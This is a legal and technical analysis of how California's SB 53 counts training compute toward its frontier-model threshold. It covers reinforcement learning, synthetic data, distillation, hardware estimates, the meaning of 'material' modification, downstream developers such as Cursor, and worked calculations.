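### Scoring models and simulated environments

Running a reward model during RL is hard to separate from generating the attempts, because reinforcement requires scores. The phrase "computing for" does not require the computing to take place inside the model that is learning. This weakens the objection a developer could raise that the reward model is a different model and that its operations train nothing.

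The case for counting the reference model is slightly stronger. Erben and colleagues include it because its output is useful only for training that particular model. Their worked example is Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama 3.1 405B. One stage of its training used direct preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the pairs takes 6 operations per parameter per token, and the reference model's forward pass takes 2. For 150 million tokens, together they come to about 5 × 10^20 operations, or one eighty-thousandth of the computing that went into the original model, which is too little for the classification to make a practical difference.

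The Commission excludes the compute used to train the reward model, and there is a good argument for doing the same in California. A reward model has its own weights and its own compute total, and a developer can use it to train many other models.

That argument is weaker for a value function, a network that predicts how well an unfinished attempt will score. Some RL methods train one alongside the main model, and the developer often has no use for it afterward. If it were as large as the main model in the example, updating it on the same 10^13 tokens would take another 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The Commission excludes this computing too, but under SB 53 it looks very much like computing for RL, so the California total could be higher than the European one on this point.

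Developers who train models to carry out tasks on a computer also need simulated environments, such as copies of websites or machines where the model can run programs. These environments mostly run on ordinary processors and involve a lot of integer arithmetic, which SB 53 counts. Read literally, the Act might cover every addition in every program the model tries out. But the amounts are tiny. A million processor cores, each performing 10^10 operations a second for 30 days, would do about 2.6 × 10^22 operations, less than 0.03% of the threshold.

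An environment takes much more compute to run when it contains a neural network. A developer may, for instance, have a second language model play the customer in a simulated support call. If that model is as large as the one in training and generates as many tokens, it doubles the compute used for generation. There is no obvious reason to count the operations of a model that judges the conversation but not those of a model that takes part in it.

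### Synthetic data and teacher models

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. Generating it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, the same as generating rollouts. SB 53 doesn't mention it, although the governor's working group had warned about the accounting it would require.

Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. A developer can store the data and use it to train several models, much like human-written text. That compute is also hard to measure, because a developer may discard most of what a model generates, and the share discarded varies with the quality filters. UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers for preference training, came from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use.

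The Commission still decided to count private synthetic data, which would have been hard to leave out because recital 111 mentions synthetic data generation. SB 53 has no such passage. Synthetic data would count toward the California total only if producing a dataset specially for a training run is computing "for" that run. That reading is possible, but it could also cover the computing that developers use to collect and filter web pages, which they don't normally include in training compute.

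Leaving the generation of synthetic data out of the count creates a problem at the boundary with RL. Suppose the developer in the example has its model write all 4 × 10^13 tokens of attempts in advance, keeps the best quarter, and then fine-tunes the model on them. As before, generation takes 3.2 × 10^25 operations and updates take 2.4 × 10^25. If generation counts in RL but not in the production of synthetic data, the total drops from 1.28 × 10^26 to 9.6 × 10^25 only because the developer did the work in a different order. A court could avoid this result by treating a model's training on its own selected attempts as RL, whatever the developer calls it.

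A related question comes up in distillation, where a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The teacher may generate text for the student, which is a form of synthetic data. It may also process the same text as the student during training and supply its probability for each possible next token, which teaches the student more than the text alone would.

Suppose a student model has 5 × 10^10 active parameters and trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens. Its teacher has 10^12 active parameters, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and processes all the same tokens.

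Training the student: 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24

Running the teacher: 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 4 × 10^25

Together these come to 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. The student is a frontier model only if the teacher's own training also counts, which would bring the total to about 3.5 × 10^26.

The text of SB 53 fairly clearly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. That training wasn't the student's original training run, and the developer isn't modifying the teacher, because the student doesn't start from the teacher's weights. The Commission also excludes the teacher's compute, as do Erben and colleagues.

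The objection is that a student can acquire much of its teacher's skill with a small fraction of the compute, 2% in this example, so the student's own total is a poor proxy for what it can do. Epoch AI lists distillation among the methods that improve capability but that compute rules often miss. Yet counting the teacher's training would classify every small model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, even one that runs on a phone. A developer that distilled another company's model often couldn't calculate its total. Counting the teacher's training would also fit poorly with the Legislature's wish to spare smaller companies behind the frontier.

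Whether to count the compute used to run the teacher is less clear. When the teacher has more than three times as many active parameters as the student, its forward passes use more compute than the student's entire training on the same tokens. If those passes take place during the student's training run and each update depends on them, "computing for the original training run" describes them well. Erben and colleagues would count them for similar reasons. If the teacher processed the text a year earlier and the developer stored the results, those results look more like a reusable dataset.

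### Measuring the total from the hardware

The figures so far depend on the size of the model and the number of tokens. A developer can also work from the chips it used, as in the earlier example of 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips:

Operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Erben and colleagues put utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, at 20% to 60% for training language models. Suppose that 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second run for 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days, at 40% utilization:

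50,000 × (2 × 10^15) × 0.4 × (2.5 × 10^6) = 10^26

At 40% utilization, the total is 10^26 operations, exactly at the threshold. At 35% it would be 8.75 × 10^25, and at 45% it would be 1.125 × 10^26, so a company near the threshold can't rely on a typical utilization figure.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 and the hardware method gives 1.4 times as much, the geometric mean is about 1.14 × 10^26. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 1.12 × 10^26. SB 53 does not prescribe a method, or a rule for cases where two reasonable estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

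SB 53 has no margin of error. The European Commission accepts any method that a developer believes to be accurate within 30%, provided that the developer documents its assumptions. With that margin, a model reported at 9.6 × 10^25 operations could have taken up to 1.25 × 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Even an error that small could leave the model in the example below the threshold on paper when it had actually crossed it, because its updates-only total is just over 4% short.

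RL makes the hardware method less reliable. A model generates its attempts one token at a time, so the chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and utilization can be far lower than during updates. If the chips reach 40% utilization during updates but only 10% during generation, a developer that applies the 40% figure to the whole RL stage would overstate the operations used in generation by a factor of four.

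The hardware method also makes it hard to separate generation, scoring and updates when they share the same chips. This can help a regulator, because the developer has less opportunity to leave something out. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators, partly because it reveals less about a model's design. A developer that believes only updates count would have to use the formula or keep separate records for each kind of work.

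The two methods can also count recomputation differently. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and calculates them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. The formula leaves out these extra operations, whereas a log of the chips' activity would normally include them.

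The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude recomputation, and the Forum explains that it doesn't make the model more capable. SB 53 has no such exclusion, and the chips do perform these operations to train the model. If the developer in the example repeated every forward pass in pre-training and the RL updates, a literal count would rise from 9.6 × 10^25 to 1.28 × 10^26. But under that count, two identical models could have a different legal status because one company's chips had less memory, which has nothing to do with the risks that concerned the Legislature.

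### Low-precision and integer arithmetic

Unlike SB 53, the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. The Frontier Model Forum recommends counting integer and floating-point operations equally at any precision. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains its database of models, likewise reports integer operations for some older models trained with them. Ignoring precision makes sense if compute is a proxy for capability. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations on 16-bit numbers.

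Precision still matters in the hardware method, because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's peak speed. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but based its calculation on the 16-bit peak speed would report half the real total. Some developers may generate rollouts at a lower precision than they use for updates, in which case they need to calculate the two separately. If different kinds of work share a chip and the developer can't separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the format with the fewest bits, which may overstate the total.

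The Legislature did not define "operation". AI chips commonly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single instruction. Chip makers count this as two operations when they state peak speeds, and so does the standard formula. A developer that counted instructions instead would cut its total roughly in half. A court would probably reject that method, because the 10^26 figure comes from the work of people who estimate training compute, and they count the multiplication and the addition separately.

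Some experimental networks avoid most multiplications. BitNet, for example, uses one-bit weights, so the chip mainly adds. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16 for such a model. They derived that number from energy use, which is about 38 times lower for each multiplication and addition that BitNet replaces. But SB 53 counts operations regardless of how much energy they use, so removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would reduce the total by only about half.

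## What makes a modification "material"

The counting rule covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (RL) and "other material modifications", but SB 53 does not define "material". Lawyers generally use the word for something important enough to affect a decision. For example, a false statement in a share prospectus is material if it could change an investor's mind. The Legislature did not say what a modification has to affect to be material. It could be the number of operations, the model's abilities or the danger the model poses.

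### Whether fine-tuning and RL must also be material

The word "other" in "other material modifications" also makes the counting rule ambiguous. The rule could treat all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as material, or it could require a developer to count them only when they are material.

Courts approach such questions with canons of construction, which are rules of thumb about how legislators use language. Under the similar-kind canon (*ejusdem generis*), a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like the ones listed. Section 3534 of California's Civil Code contains a version of it: "Particular expressions qualify those which are general." Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights through further training, so "other material modifications" should be roughly similar changes. The canon narrows only the general phrase, so it gives little support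 to a materiality test for fine-tuning.

Under the last-antecedent canon, a qualifying phrase applies only to the words just before it. The California Supreme Court used this canon in *White v. County of Sacramento* (1982), where a statute listed punitive actions against police officers, ending with "transfer for purposes of punishment". The court held that "for purposes of punishment" qualified only "transfer". Under this canon, the closing phrase in SB 53, "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", would qualify only the "other" modifications. By the same logic, "material" qualifies only the noun that follows it.

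The series-qualifier canon has the opposite effect on the closing words. The same court recognized in *People v. Corey* (1978) that a clause after a list applies to every item if it fits the first as well as the last. The clause here fits the whole list, because a developer applies fine-tuning to a model as it does other modifications. This conflict matters for changes made by another company, but it does not affect "material". An adjective normally covers a whole list only if it comes before the first item, as in "material fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other modifications".

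The better reading is therefore that all fine-tuning and RL count, and that only other changes have to be material. The word "any" before "subsequent fine-tuning" supports this. A developer could object that "other" makes fine-tuning one kind of material modification, and that ten minutes of training on a thousand examples is not material. But the Legislature may have preferred counting every run to having people argue about each one, and counting a small run adds almost nothing to the developer's total.

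Lawyers' summaries have not addressed what makes a modification "material". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, repeats the term without explaining it, and the Future of Privacy Forum omits it, referring to "subsequent fine-tuning or modifications".

### Three possible tests

A court could call a modification material if it uses a large enough share of the computing that went into the model. This test uses the same unit as the threshold, and a developer can apply it before training starts. California legislators have used such a test before. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), under the July 2024 version of SB 1047, a copy of a covered model still counted as a derivative of that model if the developer fine-tuned it with less than 3 × 10^25 operations.

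The Legislature put no such number in SB 53, however, so a court would have to invent one. Share of compute is also a poor measure of a modification's importance, since a little training can greatly change a model's behavior.

A test based on capability would avoid that problem. Legislators chose compute as a proxy for what a model can do, so a natural test is whether a modification made the model able to do more. SB 1047 again offers a precedent. It defined a "post-training modification" as modifying a covered model's capabilities "by any means", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill.

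Because the Act covers intended training, a company needs to know its status when it starts, before it can tell how much a later stage will improve the model. Measuring the improvement afterward is also difficult. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what people may get it to do in real use. A developer that did little testing would find fewer material modifications.

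The remaining possible test is whether the modification changes catastrophic risk, the Act's main concern. The Act uses "material" and "materially" several times in connection with this risk. For example, it defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", and one kind of critical safety incident has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". But these passages also count against the test, because they show that the drafters mentioned risk when they meant it.

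A more serious objection is that the test is circular. For this part of the Act, the Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. A model below the threshold therefore can't pose a catastrophic risk in the statutory sense, so a developer would have to know that its model was a frontier model before it could apply the test that determines whether it is one. The broader definition in the whistleblower provisions would not solve this, because it also assumes a frontier developer.

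The compute test fits the counting rule best, mainly because the rule exists to produce a number of operations. It also agrees with the Legislature's goals for future revisions of the definitions. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the Legislature asks the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that are simple, that companies can apply early and that outsiders can verify. Those goals make it less likely that the Legislature wanted the total to depend on a risk assessment, although they do not govern how a court reads the present text.

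### When the word changes the total

If a modification uses little compute, it rarely matters whether it is material. Suppose a court sets the cutoff at 1% of the computing already in the model. Leaving out one modification below that cutoff can keep a model under the threshold only if its earlier total was already very close:

10^26 ÷ 1.01 ≈ 9.9 × 10^25

A model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations stays below the threshold whether or not a small modification counts. For a model within 1% of the threshold, uncertainty in the compute estimate is a bigger problem than the definition of "material".

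Small modifications can matter when there are many of them. Suppose a developer starts with a model at 8.5 × 10^25 operations and makes 20 modifications of 8 × 10^23 each. Each is below 1% of the starting total, but together they add 1.6 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If the developer could judge each modification separately and exclude it as immaterial, the total would stay at 8.5 × 10^25. A court could prevent that by applying the cutoff to the modifications together. If they are all fine-tuning or RL, the problem arises only if the law is read to require that fine-tuning and RL be material too.

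The word "material" would matter much more if the cutoff were high. If a court borrowed the figure of 3 × 10^25 from SB 1047, a developer could train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, use another 2.9 × 10^25 to modify it in some way other than fine-tuning or RL, and still report only 8 × 10^25, even though the real total would be 1.09 × 10^26.

The capability test could also exclude a modification that uses a lot of compute. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and spends another 1.2 × 10^25 continuing pre-training on recent web pages. The model learns about new events, but its scores on mathematics and programming tests don't change. The total stays at 9 × 10^25 instead of rising to 1.02 × 10^26 if the developer persuades a court that this stage is neither fine-tuning nor part of the original run, and that it is immaterial because the model became no more capable.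 This is probably the most realistic case in which the meaning of "material" would decide whether SB 53 applies.

### Common changes under each test

The three tests give different results for common changes to the model from the earlier RL example. That model has 4 × 10^11 active parameters, and its pre-training took 7.2 × 10^25 operations. We assume it has 10^12 weights in total. The amounts of training data in this table are hypothetical, and the operation counts come from the standard formula.

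| Change | Operations | Share of pre-training | More capable? | More dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on 5 × 10^12 tokens | 1.2 × 10^25 | 17% | Usually | Possibly |
| Training on 10^12 tokens to add image or audio input | 2.4 × 10^24 | 3% | Yes | Possibly |
| Training on 10^11 tokens of long documents | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.3% | Yes, on long tasks | Possibly |
| Removing safety training with 10^7 tokens | 2.4 × 10^19 | Almost none | Hardly | Yes |
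| Compressing the weights to 4 bits, with a check on 10^7 tokens | 8 × 10^18 | Almost none | No | Hardly |
| Averaging the weights with another version's | 2 × 10^12 | Almost none | Often | Possibly |
| New system prompt | None | None | Sometimes | Depends on the prompt |
| Access to tools | None | None | Often greatly | Possibly |

Continued pre-training is the only change here that would pass a compute test at almost any plausible cutoff. Training on long documents uses a third of a percent of the compute, but it can make a model much more useful by letting it take in an entire software project at once. The formula undercounts training on long texts, but even if the true figure were three times as high, it would be only 1%. The capability test would probably count this training, but a compute test with a cutoff above 1% would not. Most developers would call it fine-tuning or part of pre-training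 anyway, and both of those count without any test.

To add image input, a developer often attaches an encoder, a separate network that turns an image into something the language model can process, and then trains the two together. The joint training is easy to count. The encoder may also have been trained separately, and there is a good argument for adding those operations, as with a merged model, because the encoder's weights are now part of the model. An encoder that took 10^24 operations to train would add another 1.4%.

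Merging itself would never count as material under a compute test, because averaging two sets of weights takes so little arithmetic. This makes little difference, because the compute used to train both original models belongs in the merged model's total anyway, at least if the same developer trained them.

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and runs faster but typically becomes slightly worse. Compression modifies the weights, but it would fail all three tests in most cases, though a court might consider that more people could run the compressed model. Further training by the developer to recover the lost accuracy is fine-tuning.

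The tests differ most when a developer removes safety training. A developer could do this by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies with dangerous requests, using about one three-millionth of the pre-training compute. The model's general skills would hardly change, but people could misuse them far more easily. The fine-tuning counts because the rule names fine-tuning, but it has no practical effect on the total. A court that adopted the risk test and found the modification material would still add only the 2.4 × 10^19 operations it used.

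### Changes to the surrounding software

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before every conversation. Tools are programs that a model can call, such as a web browser or a system for running code. Neither requires changing the weights, and the computing happens when people use the model.

These changes can still be important for safety. xAI (2026) lists system prompts among its safeguards because it uses them to enforce its policy of refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's highest tier of cyber risk includes a "tool-augmented" model that can by itself find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. SB 1047's definition of a post-training modification included tools, along with removing safeguards and combining a model with other software.

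SB 53 does not repeat that definition, and its wording suggests that changes to software alone do not count. It defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which treats modifying a model and combining it with software as different things. The similar-kind canon supports the same reading. A frontier model is also one that a developer "trained" with enough compute, and writing a prompt or connecting a browser does not train a model. That remains true even though the Act defines an AI model broadly, as "an engineered or machine-based system", which might include the programs around the weights.

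Training a model to use its tools well is a different matter. Developers often do this through RL, and those operations count.

### Similar phrases with different purposes

SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Courts generally presume that different words in a statute have different meanings, so "substantially modified" may not mean the same as "material" in the counting rule. The rules also serve different purposes, since the counting rule helps decide whether a model is a frontier model, while the reporting rule applies to existing frontier models and concerns whether the public needs new information.

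The required contents of the report give some indication of what "substantially modified" means. An update that makes the last report wrong about languages, output or intended uses probably calls for a new one. Adding speech output would qualify more clearly than adding image input, because the report must list the types of output a model supports but not the types of input. For large frontier developers, whose reports also cover catastrophic risk, an update that undermines their risk assessments seems substantial too.

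On this reading, a developer that removes a model's safety training would need to publish a new report, even though the change adds almost nothing to the compute total. A developer that spends 10^25 operations updating a model's knowledge would have to add them to the total but might not need a new report. *More on SB 53*, a commentary written before the bill passed, notes that the phrase also does not specify who must have made the modification.

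The phrase "material modification" also appears in the rule that a large developer must publish a changed safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. There it refers to changes to a document, so a compute test would make no sense. Raising the level of danger at which the company acts would be material, but correcting a typo would not. The Legislature evidently used "material" there in its ordinary sense of "important", which gives a developer an argument for a broader test in the counting rule. The argument is weak because a change that is important in a policy may be irrelevant to a compute total.

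California's training-data disclosure law, Assembly Bill 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data when they release a system or service, or make a "substantial modification" to one. The law defines this as a new version, release or other update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. A court might borrow this definition for "substantially modified version" in SB 53. It would fit SB 53's rule for counting compute less well because it covers entire systems and services, so adding a tool could qualify without any training.

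xAI (2025) published its disclosure under the training-data law in the same document as an earlier version of its SB 53 framework. It gave "on or about September 2024" as the start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. The shared date could mean that some of these models came from one pre-training run, though xAI did not say so. A company can therefore treat models as separate for disclosure even when much of their training compute may be the same.

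### How developers judge substantial modification

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its framework how it decides when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. This leaves the standard largely to the companies, whose published documents vary in how clearly they state one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an explicit test with two conditions, both of which must hold. When the company releases a later version of a model to outsiders, it asks whether the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and whether, in its view, the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. To check the first condition, it assesses versions of the model after each post-training run, considering factors such as their origin, size, types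 of data and scores on general benchmarks. It may then run a lighter set of automated tests for dangerous capabilities.

This combines the capability and risk tests and does not refer to a share of compute. Because it requires new or improved capabilities, it might not cover a version that is more dangerous only because it refuses fewer requests. Google DeepMind also generally treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". Two products with very different RL could therefore be versions of one model, and whether the second needed a new report would depend on the test for substantial modification.

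*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research group GovAI, credits the company with making it clearer when it reassesses new versions. It also criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

OpenAI does not give a test for substantial modification under SB 53. Its closest equivalent is a rule for updating its model reports, which it equates with California's transparency reports. For models subject to the EU's AI Act only, OpenAI commits to updating a report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for instance because further post-training materially changed the model's capabilities. More generally, OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risk profile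 has materially changed, and may use them to decide whether to update a report.

xAI takes a similar approach in its June 2026 framework. It may run smaller evaluations after it releases an updated model, after a serious incident, when it uses or integrates a model in a way that materially increases risk, or when its basis for accepting the risks has materially changed. These evaluations help it decide whether an evaluation report needs an update. xAI does not explain how large a change has to be. Its December 2025 version stated that it complied with SB 53 but contained no test for substantial modification either.

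Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The announcement describes the risks the framework covers but not how the company identifies a substantial modification. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require developers to update system cards when models are "substantially modified", the same undefined phrase.

Vague commitments were common before companies had to meet California's requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, mostly about general risk management, and found a median score of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. The study describes many elements as missing or under-specified.

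The Attorney General could argue that a large developer without a stated criterion has not met section 22757.12(a)(6). OpenAI and xAI could reply that the Act requires them only to describe how they approach the question, and that listing the events that lead to a new evaluation is enough. This reply is stronger on when they reevaluate a model than on how they then decide what counts as substantial.

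## Whether changes made by another company count

SB 53 doesn't make clear whose operations a company has to count when it builds on another company's model. The counting rule refers to "the developer", which the Legislature did not define, while the definition of a frontier developer depends on what "the person" has used. Depending on how a court interprets the two provisions together, a start-up that spends one night fine-tuning another company's model could be a frontier developer, or a model built with well over 10^26 operations could have no frontier developer.

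### Who "the developer" is

AGORA's copy of the Act defines "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "developer" alone. The word can't simply be short for "frontier developer" in the counting rule, because a company is a frontier developer only if it trains a frontier model, and the counting rule helps determine which models are frontier models.

"The developer" also can't mean only the company that did the original training run. Suppose company A trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and company B adds 1.2 × 10^26. If only A were "the developer", B's work would not be counted, and a model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train would count as one that took 4 × 10^25. So the term has to include a company that modifies a model it got from somewhere else. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" fits this reading, since the drafters could have written "its" instead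 of "a".

The words "the developer applies", which legislators added in September 2025, probably keep other companies' modifications out of the original developer's total. Under the July wording, modifications counted no matter who made them, so a company that published the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations might have crossed the threshold if another company used 2 × 10^25 more to modify it. The company making the modifications may still have to count the original developer's operations, because the rule mentions the original training run without specifying who performed it.

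The added words make the count ambiguous when three companies work on a model in turn. Suppose A trains it with 5 × 10^25 operations, B does RL with 4 × 10^25, and C does more RL with 3 × 10^25. If "the developer applies" covers the whole list of later changes, and C is the developer, then only A's original run and C's RL count, for a total of 8 × 10^25. B's operations are left out because B did neither the original run nor the latest changes. If the phrase covers only "other material modifications", as the last-antecedent canon suggests, all the RL counts and the total is the full 1.2 × 10^26. That result is more sensible, since B's training also shaped the final weights.

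### Three readings

Under the narrowest reading, each company counts only its own operations, both to decide whether a model is a frontier model and to decide whether the company is a frontier developer. On this own-compute reading, "the original training run" means the developer's own original run, so a company that downloads a model doesn't count the compute others used to train it.

Under a split reading, all the earlier compute counts toward the modified model but not toward the company that modifies it. The model is a frontier model if the earlier compute and the compute used to modify it together exceed 10^26 operations, but the company is a frontier developer only if it used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself.

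Under a full-inheritance reading, a company that modifies another company's model counts the original developer's compute plus its own. Anyone who trains a model further, even briefly, then becomes a frontier developer if the combined total is above the threshold.

The own-compute reading has the weakest support in the text. Subdivision (i)(1) defines a frontier model by how much computing went into it and does not mention a person. Yet under this reading, the same weights could be a frontier model on A's servers but not on B's.

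The choice between the other two depends on subdivision (h), which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" at least as much computing as "would meet the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)". A supporter of full inheritance would argue that the specifications in subdivision (i) include the counting rule, which covers the original run, and that the drafters could have repeated the number if they had wanted only that.

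But the counting rule measures the computing that went into a model, whereas subdivision (h) concerns the computing a person used, and B did not use the chips that A ran a year earlier. Full inheritance also makes the words about the person's use nearly redundant, because anyone who trained a frontier model would automatically satisfy them. This second point isn't decisive, since the same clause is needed to cover companies that have started a run and intend to pass the threshold.

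The Legislature's instructions for future revisions also favor the split reading. The Legislature asked the Department of Technology to keep the term "frontier developer" aimed at developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier". This implies that some developers of frontier models are not at the frontier, and a company that lightly modifies somebody else's model is an obvious example. The instructions don't control the present definition, but they indicate whom the Legislature wanted to regulate.

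### A newsletter and its reader

The disagreement surfaced before the bill passed. *More on SB 53*, an issue of the newsletter Out of Control, argued that the bill placed no obligations on companies that fine-tune or otherwise build on someone else's foundation model. It read "the person" in subdivision (h) as referring only to that person. On this reading, a company with more than $500 million in revenue could avoid the heavier duties by licensing a base model and customizing it. The author expected most large companies to adopt frontier models this way, and California to then try to regulate those companies too.

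A reader asked below the article where the bill said this. They quoted the counting rule and asked why someone who fine-tunes a model wouldn't have to count the original training run.

The reader was right that the original run counts toward the model's total, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model is itself a frontier model. But the law defines "frontier developer" separately, and the newsletter was right that fine-tuning such a model does not by itself make someone a frontier developer. It went too far in suggesting that no downstream developer has obligations. A company that uses more than 10^26 operations of its own to train another company's model further meets every part of the definition of a frontier developer, because it has trained a frontier model and used enough computing power to do it.

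### Four cases

In each of these cases, company A trains a model and company B trains it further. In the last case, B is already a frontier developer because of a different model that it trained from scratch.

| A's operations | B's operations | Total | Regulated if B counts only its own? | Regulated on the split reading? | Regulated if B inherits everything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | 10^23 (B is a start-up) | 3.001 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
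| 8 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 (B is already a frontier developer) | 2.4 × 10^26 | No | Probably, through B's other model | Yes |

The start-up's case is the best argument against full inheritance. A thousand Blackwell Ultra chips at 40% utilization could do its 10^23 operations in about 14 hours, and the work adds only 0.03% to A's total. Yet under full inheritance the start-up would have to report critical safety incidents and, if its version were new or substantially modified, publish a transparency report. It might not know that it was a frontier developer, because A may never have disclosed how much compute it used for training. This is hard to reconcile with the Legislature's wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The burden would be lighter than it sounds,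 though, because a small company can fit the basic report on one page and faces no civil penalty.

The best argument for full inheritance is that the split reading can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If A takes a model to 8 × 10^25 operations and B takes it to 1.4 × 10^26, neither company is a frontier developer, so nobody has to publish a report on the model or tell the state if it causes a disaster. All the basic duties would apply if a single company had done the same training. Two companies could train a model with up to 2 × 10^26 operations without either one passing the threshold alone, and a longer chain of companies could go further.

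A court could close part of this gap without adopting full inheritance. If A and B planned the whole project together, the court might treat them as having jointly used all the computing. It could also attribute A's operations to B if A did the base run under contract for B. SB 53 offers less textual support for this than its predecessor, SB 1047, which defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53 does not define the word. Neither approach would apply if B just downloaded a model that A had published for everyone.

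On any reading, the company that adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and A is not. A initiated the training in a loose sense, but it did not use or intend to use more than 4 × 10^25 operations.

The last case depends on the wording of section 22757.12(c), which requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report before it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The Legislature did not require the existing model to be the developer's own, though it wrote "its frontier models" in the duty to report incidents. Because B is already a frontier developer, the literal wording obliges it to report on its version of A's model, even though B's 4 × 10^25 operations would not have made it a frontier developer.

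Read literally, the same words could cover a frontier developer that runs a cloud service and offers another company's new model to customers unchanged. A court probably wouldn't read them that broadly, because the report must describe "the frontier developer" and its assessments, which implies that the company publishing it made or changed the model.

### Cursor's Composer models

A downstream developer can add a large amount of training to another company's model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued pre-training to improve the model's knowledge of code, then applied large-scale RL. Cursor executive Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the final model's training compute came from the Kimi base (Particle.news,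 *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*).

For the successor, Composer 2.5, the company started again from the same Kimi weights and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the compute this time to the company's own training and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reproduces the rest of the breakdown, with 7.5% for Kimi K2, Moonshot's earlier model, and 7.5% for the step from K2 to K2.5.

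Cursor published percentages but no number of operations. The total can be estimated from Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026):

Kimi K2: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24

Composer 2.5: (3 × 10^24) ÷ 0.075 ≈ 4 × 10^25

Cursor's share: 0.85 × (4 × 10^25) ≈ 3.4 × 10^25

By this estimate, Composer 2.5 is below California's threshold under every reading. The estimate is rough and depends on whether Cursor's percentages include rollouts, but the actual compute would have to be 2.5 times the estimate to change the result.

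If Cursor had done everything on a larger scale in the same proportions, the readings would give different results only for totals between 10^26 and about 1.18 × 10^26 operations. A model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, for example, would include about 9.4 × 10^25 of Cursor's own, so on the split reading it would be a frontier model without a frontier developer. Above the range, Cursor's 85% would exceed the threshold by itself. The range narrows as a downstream developer does a larger share of the training, so it matters less whether the rest counts toward that developer's total.

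The example also raises the questions of whether Composer 2 is a foundation model and who "used" the computing power. Cursor describes Composer 2 as a "specialized model" for software engineering, so it could argue that the model is not "designed for generality of output" and therefore not a foundation model. That argument has some force, but it would be weak for a model that still writes prose and answers general questions. As for who used the computing power, Moonshot said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that Cursor worked through a hosted RL platform run by Fireworks AI. A company that rents chips and decides what to run on them has used their computing power in the ordinary sense, so Cursor rather than Fireworks would count those operations.

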